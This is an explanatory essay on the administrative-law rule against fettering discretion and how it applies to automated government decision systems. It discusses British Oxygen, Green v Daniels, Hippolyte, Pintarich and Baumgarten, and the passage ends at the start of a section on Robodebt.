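# Automated decision systems and the rule against fettering discretion

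## The rule against fettering discretion

Administrative law governs how public officials use the powers that statutes give them. Some of these powers involve discretion, which means the official may choose between two or more lawful outcomes. One of the older rules of administrative law requires officials to make that choice case by case. An official who applies a policy so rigidly that nothing about an individual case could change the result has given up the choice in advance, which lawyers call fettering discretion. Courts in England, Australia and other common-law countries can set aside the resulting decisions through judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

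The rule against fettering discretion developed around ministers, councils and licensing clerks, but it now also bears on automated decision systems, which are software that produces or largely determines an administrative outcome such as a tax debt or a welfare payment. Much of this software applies the same fixed rules to every file. Agencies want that consistency, and it often doesn't breach the rule against fettering, even though it appears to. The statute may have given the official no discretion, the fixed rule may come from the legislature rather than the agency, or the agency may have written the rule but kept someone available who can depart from it. The distinctions between these situations come from disputes that didn't involve computers.

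### Powers, duties, policies and legislative rules

Suppose a statute provides that a town council may license food stalls. The council then has a discretionary power, so it can lawfully grant or refuse a trader's request for a pitch outside the railway station. Suppose the statute also provides that the council's clerk must enter every licensed trader in a public register. The clerk has no choice about this once a licence exists, so it is a duty, sometimes called a ministerial act.

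The council receives hundreds of applications, so it adopts a guideline against stalls within 100 metres of a school. This policy helps it decide quickly and consistently, but lacks the force of law. In his 1980 article *Courts, Tribunals and Government Policy*, the Australian legal scholar Dennis Pearce described such statements as no more than the government's understanding of what the legislation means and how officials should apply it. A trader who wants a pitch near a school only in August, when the school is closed, can therefore expect the council to consider that fact.

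Suppose a minister makes a regulation under the statute that bars anyone under seventeen from holding a licence. This is a legislative rule, and it binds the council as much as the applicant. The council must refuse a sixteen-year-old, however strong the case, and doing so does not fetter its discretion because it has none over applicants of that age.

### From Kynoch to British Oxygen

The usual starting point is *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch*, reported in 1919. Lord Reid retold its facts in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords case that gave the rule its modern form. Kynoch owned land beside the Thames and needed the Port Authority's permission to build a deep-water wharf. The Authority refused on the ground that Parliament had given it the job of providing such facilities. Kynoch lost its challenge because the Authority had first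 considered the application fully on its merits.

Lord Justice Bankes drew a distinction in passing that has lasted. A public body may adopt a policy, tell an applicant what it is, hear the applicant, and then apply the policy unless the case is exceptional, but it may not resolve "not to hear any application of a particular character by whomsoever made".

London County Council had recently done something close to that. Its by-law prohibited the sale of any article in a park without the council's consent. When someone applied to sell pamphlets about the National League of the Blind, the council wrote back, with an apology, that it had decided to issue no permits for literature and could make no exception "even in a most deserving case". In *R v London County Council, ex parte Corrie* (1918), the court held the refusal invalid. Pearce uses the case as his example of the error, and it is a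 very clear one because the council expressly ruled out exceptions.

*British Oxygen* was less clear-cut. Until 1966 British firms could claim investment allowances as of right. The Industrial Development Act 1966 replaced the allowances with grants, which the Board of Trade "may" make towards approved spending on new plant, at an ordinary rate of 20 per cent. The Board decided to pay nothing on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen sold industrial gases in metal cylinders that cost it about £20 each, so they fell below the threshold. In the three years after the Act came into force, it spent more than £4 million on some 200,000 cylinders. At the ordinary rate, the grant would have come to over £800,000.

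The company asked for declarations that the Board could not refuse a grant solely because each cylinder cost less than £25, and that it had a duty to pay grants on all qualifying expenditure. Lord Reid found nothing in the Act to indicate when the Board should pay an eligible applicant and when it should not. Parliament had fixed the conditions of eligibility and left the rest to the Board, subject to an annual report, so no firm had a right to a grant. Nothing in the Act prevented the minister, who had by then taken over the Board's role, from adopting a limiting rule if he thought good administration required one, so long as he acted in good faith and not so unreasonably that he could not really have exercised any discretion.

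The remaining argument, from *Kynoch*, was that an authority may not bind itself for the future. Lord Reid saw nothing wrong with what Bankes had said, but he declined to apply it literally to a ministry with many similar applications. Such a ministry will probably have developed "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule". He had no objection to that, provided the authority remained willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say", which did not require an oral hearing. British Oxygen had been writing to the Board since May 1966, officials had carefully considered everything it put to them, and Lord Reid had no doubt that they would continue to do so. He therefore upheld the £25 policy, although the company's letters had not changed the Board's position.

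The Board may not have had a very open mind. In a letter of October 1967, it had told the company that even if the courts found the disputed equipment eligible, it would "feel bound to refuse" a grant, because the equipment served mainly to distribute gas and government policy was against paying for distribution. None of the judges counted the letter against the Board. *British Oxygen* sets a low standard of openness, and Viscount Dilhorne would have set a lower one. He thought it "somewhat pointless" for officials to consider applications that their own policy already ruled out, when anyone who objected could ask them to change the policy. He left open whether an outright refusal to consider an item under £25 would have been unlawful. The other three judges agreed with Lord Reid.

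The same judgment also shows the effect of a legislative rule. British Oxygen wanted grants for its road tankers as well as its cylinders. The Act's definition of plant excluded vehicles, with narrow exceptions, and the Lords held that a tanker was a vehicle. No official had the power to pay a grant for the tankers, however strong the company's case. By contrast, the Board had set the £25 limit itself, so it had to keep listening to arguments against it.

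Pearce drew a working rule from this that depends on how often a discretion arises. If it arises only occasionally, the official must ask in each case whether the policy suits it. For example, an English court upheld a refusal of planning permission near the Jodrell Bank telescope because the planners had considered the particular application before applying their policy against building there. If there are many applications, officials may disregard an individual's representations unless they raise something new or challenge the policy itself, so the applicant has to show that the case is unusual. Agencies automate high-volume work first, so software will most often have to meet this more relaxed version of the rule.

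### Green v Daniels

Karen Green, aged sixteen, registered with the Commonwealth Employment Service on 25 November 1976 and finished school in Hobart the next day. When she returned with her exam results on 20 December, she learned that there were no jobs and that, under instructions from the Director-General of Social Security, school leavers would not receive unemployment benefit until 22 February 1977. She sued on 24 December. Justice Stephen of the High Court of Australia ruled in her favour in April 1977, and within a week a minister put the judgment into the parliamentary record (Australian House of Representatives, *Excerpts from House of Representatives Official Hansard, No. 16, 1997*, 1977).

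Stephen held that a student becomes unemployed on leaving school for good and starting to look for work. The Social Services Act also required an applicant to have taken reasonable steps to find a job, but this did not entitle the Department to impose "a quite arbitrary time of almost 3 months" before it would accept that anyone had done so. The Department's worry about abuse could not justify "a requirement which finds no place in the legislation". Green did not win her money at that stage, because Stephen refused to declare that she had qualified before 22 February. Whether she had qualified depended on her own circumstances and was for the Director-General to determine.

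Pearce rightly classes the case among policies that are invalid in themselves, although it resembles *Corrie* in that an agency adopted a blanket rule and turned away everyone on the wrong side of it. The 1966 Act gave the Board of Trade no criteria for choosing among eligible applicants, so the £25 limit filled a gap in the Act. The Social Services Act did contain a test, and the February date contradicted it. Willingness to consider exceptions could make the £25 limit lawful, but the date would have been invalid regardless.

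Defending the government in Parliament, the Minister for Health said that the Department had paid about 100 special benefits to school leavers in hardship. In the same debate the opposition leader, Gough Whitlam, cited official figures of 34,455 claims by school leavers between late November and the start of the new school year. Even if officials had granted many more special benefits, they would still have been applying the wrong test for unemployment benefit, because special benefit was a separate payment.

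The two kinds of error can overlap. Stephen described Green's grievance as the loss of an opportunity to satisfy the Director-General that she qualified, which is close to saying that the decision-maker shut its ears. A line of code can contain either error, but they need different remedies. An agency can cure a fetter by letting someone hear exceptions, but it has to remove a test that contradicts the statute.

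### The rule in statute, and the wrong form

Australia put this ground of review into legislation in the same year as *Green*. Section 5(2)(f) of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 treats as an improper exercise of power "an exercise of a discretionary power in accordance with a rule or policy" where the official acts "without regard to the merits" of the particular case. The wording is close to Bankes. Pearce asked early on whether it also includes Lord Reid's allowance for mass administration. He expected the Federal Court to say yes, but thought the opposite answer was possible because, on a literal reading, an official who approves the thousandth similar file because it raises nothing new has paid no regard to its merits. That stricter reading would leave much high-volume processing open to legal challenge.

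In England the rule is still judge-made, and the Court of Appeal restated it on 21 November 2025 in *Hippolyte, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025). Jeanell Hippolyte came to Britain from St Lucia in 2000, aged seventeen. Her father had lived there since 1956. In 2018 the Home Office set up the Windrush Scheme to help long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children document their status. A child in Hippolyte's position could get indefinite leave to remain only if she had lived in Britain continuously since arriving. Hippolyte had returned to St Lucia when her studies ended, after the Home Office wrote to her that her time as a student gave her no claim to stay.

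The Windrush Scheme is a policy that rests on section 3(1)(b) of the Immigration Act 1971, under which the Secretary of State may give leave to remain to people who are not British citizens. The Supreme Court has said that the section's terms "could not be wider". Hippolyte's lawyers asked the Home Office to use that power to waive the residence requirement. The Home Office answered that discretion was "not considered appropriate to apply as mandatory requirements have not been met". Lord Justice Singh took the word "as" to show that officials had treated her failure to meet the policy as their reason for not considering whether to depart from it. He held that this was a failure to exercise the discretion at all.

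The Home Office's main defence was that anyone who wanted it to exercise the wider power had to apply on the proper form, and Hippolyte had used the Windrush form. The Court of Appeal thought she had picked the form closest to her circumstances, but it also rejected the argument in principle. A public body may have a policy about how people should apply, but the rule against fettering covers that policy too, so officials may not enforce it so rigidly that a request goes unread. Singh gave the example of an authority that accepts applications only online and receives a letter from someone without a computer. He added that insisting on particular forms also tempts officials to look at one aspect of a person's situation at a time and lose sight of the whole.

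This may be the most useful part of the judgment for automated systems. A web portal with fixed fields is a required form, and an applicant whose circumstances fit none of the fields is in much the same position as the letter-writer. *Discretion restated* (2026), a briefing for public bodies by the law firm Capsticks, makes a similar connection, warning against a "computer says no" approach and against losing the ability to exercise discretion in the pursuit of efficiency.

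### When the ground succeeds

No judgment sets out a checklist, but the cases taken together suggest that a claim of fettering needs three conditions:

1. The power is discretionary.
2. The constraint on it is a policy and not a legislative rule.
3. The merits of the case cannot reach anyone able to depart from the policy.

Whether a power is discretionary depends on the statute as a whole. "May" usually signals a choice, but counsel can argue that it means "shall" in a particular Act. Lord Reid noted that nobody had argued this in *British Oxygen*. If the statute imposes a duty once certain facts exist, an official who applies it without exception is not fettering a discretion.

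The line between policy and legislative rule is mostly clear, but Britain's Immigration Rules have features of both. Formally, they are a statement of the Home Secretary's administrative practice and not law, but she must lay them before Parliament, and either House can disapprove them. For that reason, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Hippolyte*, English judges have held that the Rules may be mandatory and that the rule against fettering does not apply to them. It does apply to the Home Secretary's remaining power to let someone stay outside the Rules. An official may therefore apply the Rules strictly when refusing an application made under them, but must consider whether to make an exception when someone asks the Home Secretary to go beyond them.

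Most disputes depend on the last condition, which concerns what officials do more than what the policy says. English courts accept that a policy can be in absolute terms, with no "normally" or "save in exceptional cases", if the people who apply it are in fact prepared to make exceptions. Conversely, qualifying words in a policy should be no defence if the clerk who reads the applicant's letter has no authority to depart from the policy and the manager who has that authority never sees the letter. By the same reasoning, software whose rules contain no exceptions is not unlawful for that reason alone, and an override (an official's power to replace the system's output in an individual case) does not help if nobody ever has occasion to use it.

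A claimant who cannot show all this may still have another ground of review, and some of these lie close by.

An official acts under dictation when they let someone else make the choice in a particular case. Section 5(2)(e) of the Australian Act covers this. In Pearce's clearest example, the Premier of Quebec told the province's licensing commission to cancel the licence of a restaurant owner who supported the Jehovah's Witnesses, and the commission complied.

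Unlawful delegation concerns who exercised the power. According to *Fetter of discretion*, from the Hong Kong legal-information site CLIC, the general position is that only the body given a discretion by statute may exercise it, unless it is lawfully delegated. A decision by an unauthorised person is unlawful even if that person was flexible, and a properly authorised delegate can still fetter the discretion.

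An official who ignores a relevant consideration has exercised the discretion but left out something that mattered. In *Hippolyte*, Singh distinguished this error from failing to exercise the discretion at all, because the difference affects the remedy. If officials have never exercised the discretion, a court should be especially wary of guessing what they would have done.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian court considered whether an automated letter with no mental process behind it was a decision at all. Some legislatures have also passed statutes on what a computer may decide.

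### Why officials must keep an open mind

The orthodox justification for the rule is legislative intent. Parliament could have laid down a fixed rule but gave an official a choice instead, so it must have wanted somebody to choose. Court of Appeal judges reason this way in *Hippolyte* when they speak of the discretion that Parliament has conferred. But the intention is often a guess. Lord Reid found no guidance in the 1966 Act on how to distribute grants, and Parliament might have been content for the Board to distribute them by rule. The argument is stronger as a point about who may make binding rules. A rigid policy has the effect of legislation without having gone through a legislature, which was Whitlam's complaint about the school leavers. This would also explain why the Immigration Rules may be rigid when the Windrush Scheme may not, because Parliament had a chance to reject the Rules.

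Others defend the rule as a way of avoiding error. Policies use things that are easy to check as proxies for things that matter, and any proxy will sometimes give the wrong result. The High Court judge in *Hippolyte* called continuous residence a "proxy" for strong ties to the United Kingdom, but it may fail for a woman with seven siblings in the country and a gap in her residence. Officials who hear exceptions can catch some of these cases, but they can also be persuaded to make bad exceptions, and hearing them takes time away from other applications. Across 200,000 gas cylinders, it is far from obvious that case-by-case judgement would have produced fewer mistakes than the £25 threshold. Avoiding error supports flexibility in some schemes and rigidity in others, so it is a weak basis for a rule that applies to all of them.

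Adam Perry argues in *The Flexibility Rule in Administrative Law* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2017) that the point of the rule is to let people take part in decisions that affect them. This fits the test judges apply, which is whether the authority listened, not whether it reached a better answer. It also explains the outcome in *Hippolyte*, where the court sent the case back while warning that the applicant might well lose again. Pearce made a similar observation in 1980, when he wrote that an applicant who feels unheard will take no comfort from learning that the department has heard it all before.

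English legislation fits less well with the idea that participation has value whatever the result. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. That would be an odd reason to refuse a remedy if participation had such value. The Court of Appeal has roughly reconciled the two by treating the threshold as high, especially where officials never exercised their discretion, but Parliament plainly cares about results.

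One objection to all three justifications is that firm rules treat people equally and let them plan, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets. Pearce conceded that an inflexible rule would seem to guarantee equal treatment, but answered that cases which look alike may not be. Viscount Dilhorne pointed out that a published threshold spares firms the expense of hopeless applications, and that an exception for British Oxygen's bulk orders would have favoured big buyers over small ones who bought the same cylinders. Exceptions tend to go to people who know they can ask and can pay someone to ask well. The law recognises this concern, since someone harmed by an agency's departure from its own policy may also be able to challenge it.

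English law has settled on a compromise in which officials apply the policy to ordinary cases and the applicant has to show why a case is not ordinary. This is fair to a company that could correspond with the Board of Trade for more than a year and then take it to the House of Lords. It is much less useful to someone who does not know that there is a policy, or that anyone could make an exception to it.

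## Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation

In Joseph Pintarich's tax dispute, Australian judges disagreed about whether an official had made a decision at all. They were considering a letter that an officer had produced from a computer template and never read. When a court asks whether an official fettered a discretion, there is usually a decision to review, and the court examines how the official reached it.

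### The letter

Pintarich did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. He blamed a long divorce, during which a trustee had controlled his assets. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of that was tax, and about $335,000 was general interest charge, which tax legislation imposes on overdue debts. Two weeks later his accountant, Drew Smith, asked the office to remit (waive) all of the interest.

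The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could lawfully exercise the waiver power in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He and Pintarich spoke by telephone on 4 or 5 December and understood their agreement differently. The trial judge, Justice Tracey, set out both versions in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February "it will all be over and done with", and he remembered asking for that in writing to take to the bank. Celantano's note recorded that the office wanted the tax of $821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Tracey thought both men could be right if "it" meant only the tax, but he accepted that Pintarich might have understood it to mean everything.

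Celantano then keyed some data into one of the hundreds of bulk-letter templates that the office kept. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location. It was dated Monday 8 December and carried the Deputy Commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the November balance. Celantano later testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there and that he could not explain how it had got in.

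Pintarich's bank lent him the money based on the letter, and he paid on the due date. By then the office had sent him three more statements of account, each with a larger balance than the last because interest was still accruing. In February Smith asked for an update. Celantano replied the same day that the agreement had covered only the tax and that he was still reviewing the request about interest.

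In May 2015 the office waived some recent interest because it had been slow to reply, but it refused the rest of the request and demanded $344,604.90 within fourteen days. In August it refused again and told Pintarich that the December letter had gone out in error. Pintarich applied again. On 13 May 2016 the Deputy Commissioner waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He refused to waive the rest because the later statements should have alerted Pintarich that he still owed money.

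### The power to waive interest

Under section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953, the Commissioner of Taxation "may remit all or a part" of the interest charge. If the charge arose from late payment, as Pintarich's did, the Commissioner must first be satisfied that one of three grounds applies. The first is that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit the effects of the circumstances that did. The second is that the taxpayer did cause the delay but took such steps, and remission would be fair and reasonable. The third is much broader and covers special circumstances that make remission fair and reasonable, as well as cases where remission is "otherwise appropriate".

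This power is discretionary. Two conscientious officers could disagree about whether a waiver is fair, and an officer who thinks it is fair still has to choose how much to waive. Pintarich had no right to a waiver of any particular sum, however good his excuse.

Celantano had authority to waive the whole amount, but he believed that an internal policy limited officers of his rank to $75,000. The limit does not look like a fetter, because it sent large requests to a more senior officer, who did consider this one. It still mattered in court because Tracey treated Celantano's belief that he lacked authority as evidence that he had not decided anything about the interest in December.

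Nobody argued that the tax office had fettered its discretion. Pintarich sued under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, but he relied on its grounds for decisions made without jurisdiction or statutory authority, not on the ground about applying a policy regardless of the merits. He argued that the December letter had already waived almost all of the interest, so by 2016 the Deputy Commissioner had nothing left to decide and could not reverse the waiver. Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to what the computer had produced, whereas people who complain of fettering by software usually want its output set aside. A fettering claim would probably have failed anyway, because officers had considered his case three times and made some concession to him the last time.

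### A conclusion and an overt act

Tracey dismissed the case in August 2017. He thought that reading the letter as settling the old interest would be strained, and he found that Celantano had not deliberated about the waiver. Pintarich appealed to a Full Court, a bench of three Federal Court judges. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three disagreed with Tracey about the letter. Its heading and first sentence referred to Pintarich's account, which covered both tax and interest, and an ordinary reader would take a "payout figure" to be the amount that clears a debt. The natural meaning of the letter was that the office had agreed to take $839,115.43 for everything.

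Pintarich still lost, by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest under section 8AAG requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward, objective expression of that conclusion. The letter could be that expression. But Pintarich had not challenged Tracey's findings of fact, and on those findings neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest by 8 December. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay money he already owed, which the majority treated as a separate matter from the waiver.

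The majority took the two elements from *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs*, a refugee case that did not involve automated decision-making. On 12 June 1998 a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed his decision and gave it to the registry for processing. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions. The registry sealed copies of the decision four days later and then posted one. In 1999 Justice Finn held that the member could no longer change his mind when the submissions arrived. He wrote that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then translating it into an overt act that gives it finality. The three judges who heard the appeal in 2000 disagreed about how this statement applied to the facts, but all accepted it.

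*Semunigus* is rather weak support for the way the majority used it. Everyone in that case agreed that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and disputed only when his conclusion became final. Finn also introduced his statement with the words "For present purposes I am prepared to hold", which suggests he was not announcing a general theory of decisions. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged that their case turned on the other half of the statement. They replied that it accurately described what decisions generally involve, that later courts had approved it, and that they saw no reason to treat a waiver of interest differently. One of those courts, in 2017, included Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*.

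The majority also had to deal with a Western Australian case in which two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one application, and the state's Court of Appeal held that it had thereby decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had considered refusing it. The majority thought the situation unusual because granting one permit necessarily ruled out the other, and noted that the case was about what counts as a decision under review legislation. They accepted that Finn's statement might not suit every issue.

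The wording of section 8AAG offered a narrower basis for the same result. The Commissioner can waive late-payment interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, and there was no sign that Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. The majority mentioned this as a possible further basis but did not need to rely on it. It might have been the better ground, because it depends on the wording of this particular power rather than on a general account of decisions. The court could then have left open what the law requires for powers that do not depend on an official's state of mind.

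Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that people might think the outcome unfair and might doubt whether they could rely on letters from government. They answered that the facts were "quite unusual", and that an agency would normally need evidence to show that no one had reached the conclusion stated in its letter. Here the evidence was good, because Celantano's note of the telephone call predated the letter and supported his account of what he had meant.

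### Justice Kerr's dissent

Kerr agreed with the majority about what the letter meant and agreed that Celantano had not intended to waive the interest, but he thought the letter was still a decision. People sometimes decide things without thinking about them explicitly, as the shire had, and sometimes make decisions they did not intend. A court order that, through a slip, does not express what the judge intended is still an order and takes effect, though there are procedures for correcting it.

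Kerr thought courts should look closely at the facts of each case instead of comparing them with a standard definition. They should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the overt act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, on a request that the tax office had allocated to him and that he had authority to grant in full. The resulting letter looked like the outcome of that request. Kerr contrasted this with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which the recipient could safely ignore. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs and sends it without checking. That official could not disown the letter by saying he had meant something different. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the half of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay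 while treating the other half as no decision.

The best-known part of the dissent concerns automation. Kerr wrote that Finn's description was still accurate for most valid decisions but "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He said government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with humans involved only if somebody sought a review. He argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and must allow for decisions made partly or wholly without human mental input. For the same reason, he doubted the majority's prediction that cases like this one would be rare.

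These remarks go further than Kerr's reasons for finding in Pintarich's favour. In applying his test, he relied on the fact that a person had considered the request, reached a view and entered data to give effect to it. The template produced standard wording that did not match what the officer meant. It was not used to assess Pintarich's divorce or to choose how much interest to forgive. The facts of *Pintarich* are closer to those of a clerical error, although people often cite it as a case about machines making decisions. Neither the majority nor Kerr had to say what would follow if software had assessed the request by itself.

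Kerr also pointed to an argument the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to make, which was that the letter was a decision, or at least purported to be one, but was invalid because of a serious legal error. In some circumstances an agency may treat such a decision as having no legal effect and decide again. Kerr said he could not find for the Deputy Commissioner on this ground because the Deputy Commissioner had disowned it. But the argument shows that a court could adopt Kerr's wider idea of a decision without binding agencies to every computer error.

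### What the ruling means for software and discretion

On the majority's reasoning, an automated system that refused or granted waivers without an officer's involvement would not be exercising the power in section 8AAG, because nobody would have reached a conclusion about the individual request. The same would apply to other discretionary powers unless their context indicated otherwise. Parliament can change this by enacting deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of an official or agency. These provisions are becoming more common, and Kerr mentioned one, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011.

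The requirement that someone reach a conclusion is different from the rule against fettering, and a system can satisfy one and not the other. If an officer looks at each of the system's recommendations and approves every one because the agency's policy tells her to, she has probably reached a conclusion each time, which is all that *Pintarich* requires. But she has fettered her discretion if nothing in the file could have changed her answer. If instead the software contains dozens of exceptions for illness, divorce and natural disasters, but sends out its results without anyone seeing them, the policy is flexible but there is no decision on the majority's test.

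An agency might reply that the mental process took place earlier, when senior officials approved the rules in the software. This argument may work for a duty, but it is harder to make for a discretionary power, because an official who claims to have settled thousands of future requests by approving a set of rules comes close to admitting a fetter. The agency would have to show that those requests could still reach someone able to depart from the rules.

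### Whether automated output can escape review

More worryingly, *Pintarich* could limit access to the courts. Section 5 of the 1977 Act, which contains the fettering ground, allows a person to seek review of a "decision". If an automated refusal is not a decision because no one thought about it, an agency could argue that there is nothing to review. This argument would be stronger the less human attention a system involved, so the agencies with the most rigid systems would be the hardest to challenge.

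The majority asked whether the Deputy Commissioner had exercised a power in December 2014, not whether a decision was reviewable under the 1977 Act. They said that the cases on reviewability gave "only limited, if any, assistance" with their question, and thought Tracey J had not needed to rely on them. Pintarich also had no difficulty obtaining judicial review, because he challenged the decision made in 2016, which officials had certainly thought about.

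Even if a court extended the mental-process requirement to the 1977 Act, an applicant could still use section 7, which allows a person to challenge an official's failure to make a required decision. Someone who had received only an automated refusal could adopt the agency's own argument that nobody had yet decided the application, and ask the court to order somebody to do so. A successful fettering claim would bring much the same remedy. To use section 7, however, the applicant must show a duty to decide, and some discretionary powers carry no duty even to consider using them.

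Outside the 1977 Act, section 39B of the Judiciary Act 1903 gives the Federal Court power to issue orders against officers of the Commonwealth, including orders to perform a legal duty or to stop acting unlawfully. Section 75(v) of the Constitution gives the High Court a similar power that Parliament cannot remove. Neither power depends on there being a "decision" in the sense of the 1977 Act. Both are more technical, though, and a claimant generally has to show a more serious kind of legal error. Neither has an equivalent of section 13 of the 1977 Act, which lets people demand written reasons for many of the decisions they can challenge. Someone who suspects that a fixed rule in software determined their case may need those reasons to find out.

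The effect of the mental-process requirement also depends heavily on who needs the decision to exist. If an agency has to make a decision before it can cancel a licence, a finding that it made none helps the licence holder, who keeps the licence. Pintarich, however, needed a decision, because the interest accrued automatically under the legislation and only a decision could relieve him of it. The requirement is therefore hardest on people who receive a computer-generated message that they will get a benefit or be let off a debt.

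Such people might look to private law instead. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter had formed a contract, or that the tax office was estopped (legally barred from going back on a statement he had relied on). He applied to add both arguments. The court refused because he had not raised them at trial, where the Deputy Commissioner might have called different evidence in response. Kerr agreed with the refusal but thought the new grounds "not without potential merit". No court has therefore ruled on whether either argument would have succeeded.

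### Reactions in 2018

Pintarich asked the High Court for special leave, which is permission to appeal. The court refused on 17 October 2018 because the proposed appeal had insufficient prospects of success, as Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reported. A refusal of special leave does not create a precedent, so the majority's reasoning has only the authority of a Full Federal Court decision.

A week later, senators questioned the tax office's leaders about the case at a committee hearing. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that a deputy commissioner agreed the episode was "a bad look", and that the Commissioner said the office needed to revisit its systems, particularly its templates. Another senior official told the senators that the office would take steps to make its automatic letters reliable. These were sensible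 responses to the error in Pintarich's letter, but they did not include a promise to honour future letters that contained errors.

Tax professionals were unimpressed. A contributor to the blog of The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, found the question of whether a decision had been made interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. Campbell feared that the Commissioner could now argue in other disputes over automated letters that no mental process had taken place. This is possible, but the majority expected an agency to prove such a claim, and few officers will have evidence such as a note of a telephone call from the previous week that contradicts their letter.

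Anna Huggins's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) was the fullest scholarly criticism of the judgment at the time. She called the failed application to the High Court a missed opportunity to rethink what counts as a decision, and argued that people would lose trust in government if officials could retract computer-generated communications. The majority thought the situation would seldom arise, but Huggins cited a 2017 news report that had counted 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies expressly authorising computers to make decisions. The figure shows how common automation had become, but it is weaker evidence that *Pintarich* would recur, because Parliament has already dealt with the missing mental process in provisions like these. The problem is more likely to arise where an agency has automated its work without such a provision, as the tax office had with its letters.

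### Baumgarten and the objective approach

In February 2026 another Full Court considered an agency's claim that it had made no decision. The case began in May 2024, when Celine Baumgarten posted on X criticising a teacher over a "Queer Club" for primary school pupils. Someone complained to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, who can order platforms to remove seriously abusive material. An officer, Samantha Caruana, concluded that the post did not meet the legal definition of such material. She still wrote to X through its portal for legal requests, and the Tribunal that later heard the case found that she had entered "Section 7, Online Safety Act 2021" as the legal basis. X blocked the post in Australia. The regulator was sending a few hundred of these informal "complaint alerts" a year, but it issued only three or four formal removal notices in the year before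 the Tribunal's decision.

Baumgarten could ask the Tribunal to review a decision to give a removal notice. The regulator argued that there had been no such decision. It relied on *Semunigus* and *Pintarich* to argue that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and Caruana had concluded that she could not order the removal. The Tribunal looked instead at what she had sent and how X would understand it, and held that it amounted to a removal notice. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the regulator's appeal in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026).

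Chief Justice Mortimer and Justice Beach held that the Tribunal was right to treat Caruana's intentions as relevant but not decisive. They drew on a late-1970s case in which an official had revoked a customs warehouse licence without the power to do so. Justice Brennan wrote in that case that a "decision is a fact, to be distinguished from its legal consequences", and held that a tribunal could review the revocation even though it was invalid. If tribunals could review only lawful decisions, they would have to turn away people affected by unlawful ones, who have the strongest complaints.

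Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent*, a law firm's commentary on the case, reports that only the third judge, Justice Horan, discussed *Pintarich* in any depth. He distinguished it because the legislation was different and because Pintarich had not used any right to go to the Tribunal. The firm advises that *Pintarich* still stands but that lawyers should treat it with caution. Janina Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, goes a little further, suggesting that if a reasonable person would take an automated system's output for a decision, governments may no longer be able to avoid review by arguing that the output involved no human mental process.

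That would largely remove the worry about access to review, but *Baumgarten* does not quite establish it. Caruana wrote to X deliberately and knew what she was sending, so the judges did not have to consider a communication that nobody had thought about. The regulator's barrister had also accepted that the Tribunal should look at the communication objectively, so there was little argument about the principle. The case also concerned a tribunal's power to review decisions on their merits under one Act, not a court's power under the 1977 Act.

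Boughey also thinks that Pintarich might have lost even on an objective approach, because it may not have been reasonable for him to believe that the letter dealt with his request for a waiver. That view is hard to reconcile with the Federal Court of Australia's 2018 decision, in which all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that his payment would clear the interest too. The majority added that the letter could be read in more than one way, but on the more natural reading he would have had a good case.

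The two rulings may conflict less than the commentary suggests, because the courts were defining a decision for different purposes. *Baumgarten* concerned whether an affected person could obtain a review, and it makes sense to set that threshold low. In *Pintarich*, the court had to determine whether an official had exercised a statutory power in a way that bound the agency from then on, which is a reason to set a higher one. The *Pintarich* majority left room for this distinction when they distinguished the polo case as one about review legislation. If later courts adopt it, an automated letter that nobody had considered could count as a decision its recipient can challenge, but not as one that waives a debt.

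## Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were social security overpayments. The government later accepted that it had pursued about 433,000 people for debts without a proper legal basis. The Robodebt litigation was mainly about the evidence officials need before they can decide that someone owes money, whereas the court in *Pintarich* had to determine whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision at all.

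Robodebt's main fault was that officials claimed debts they had no evidence for. Parts of the scheme also restricted their judgement, and people sometimes describe it as taking away their discretion, but the law never gave them a choice about whether a debt existed.

### From data match to debt

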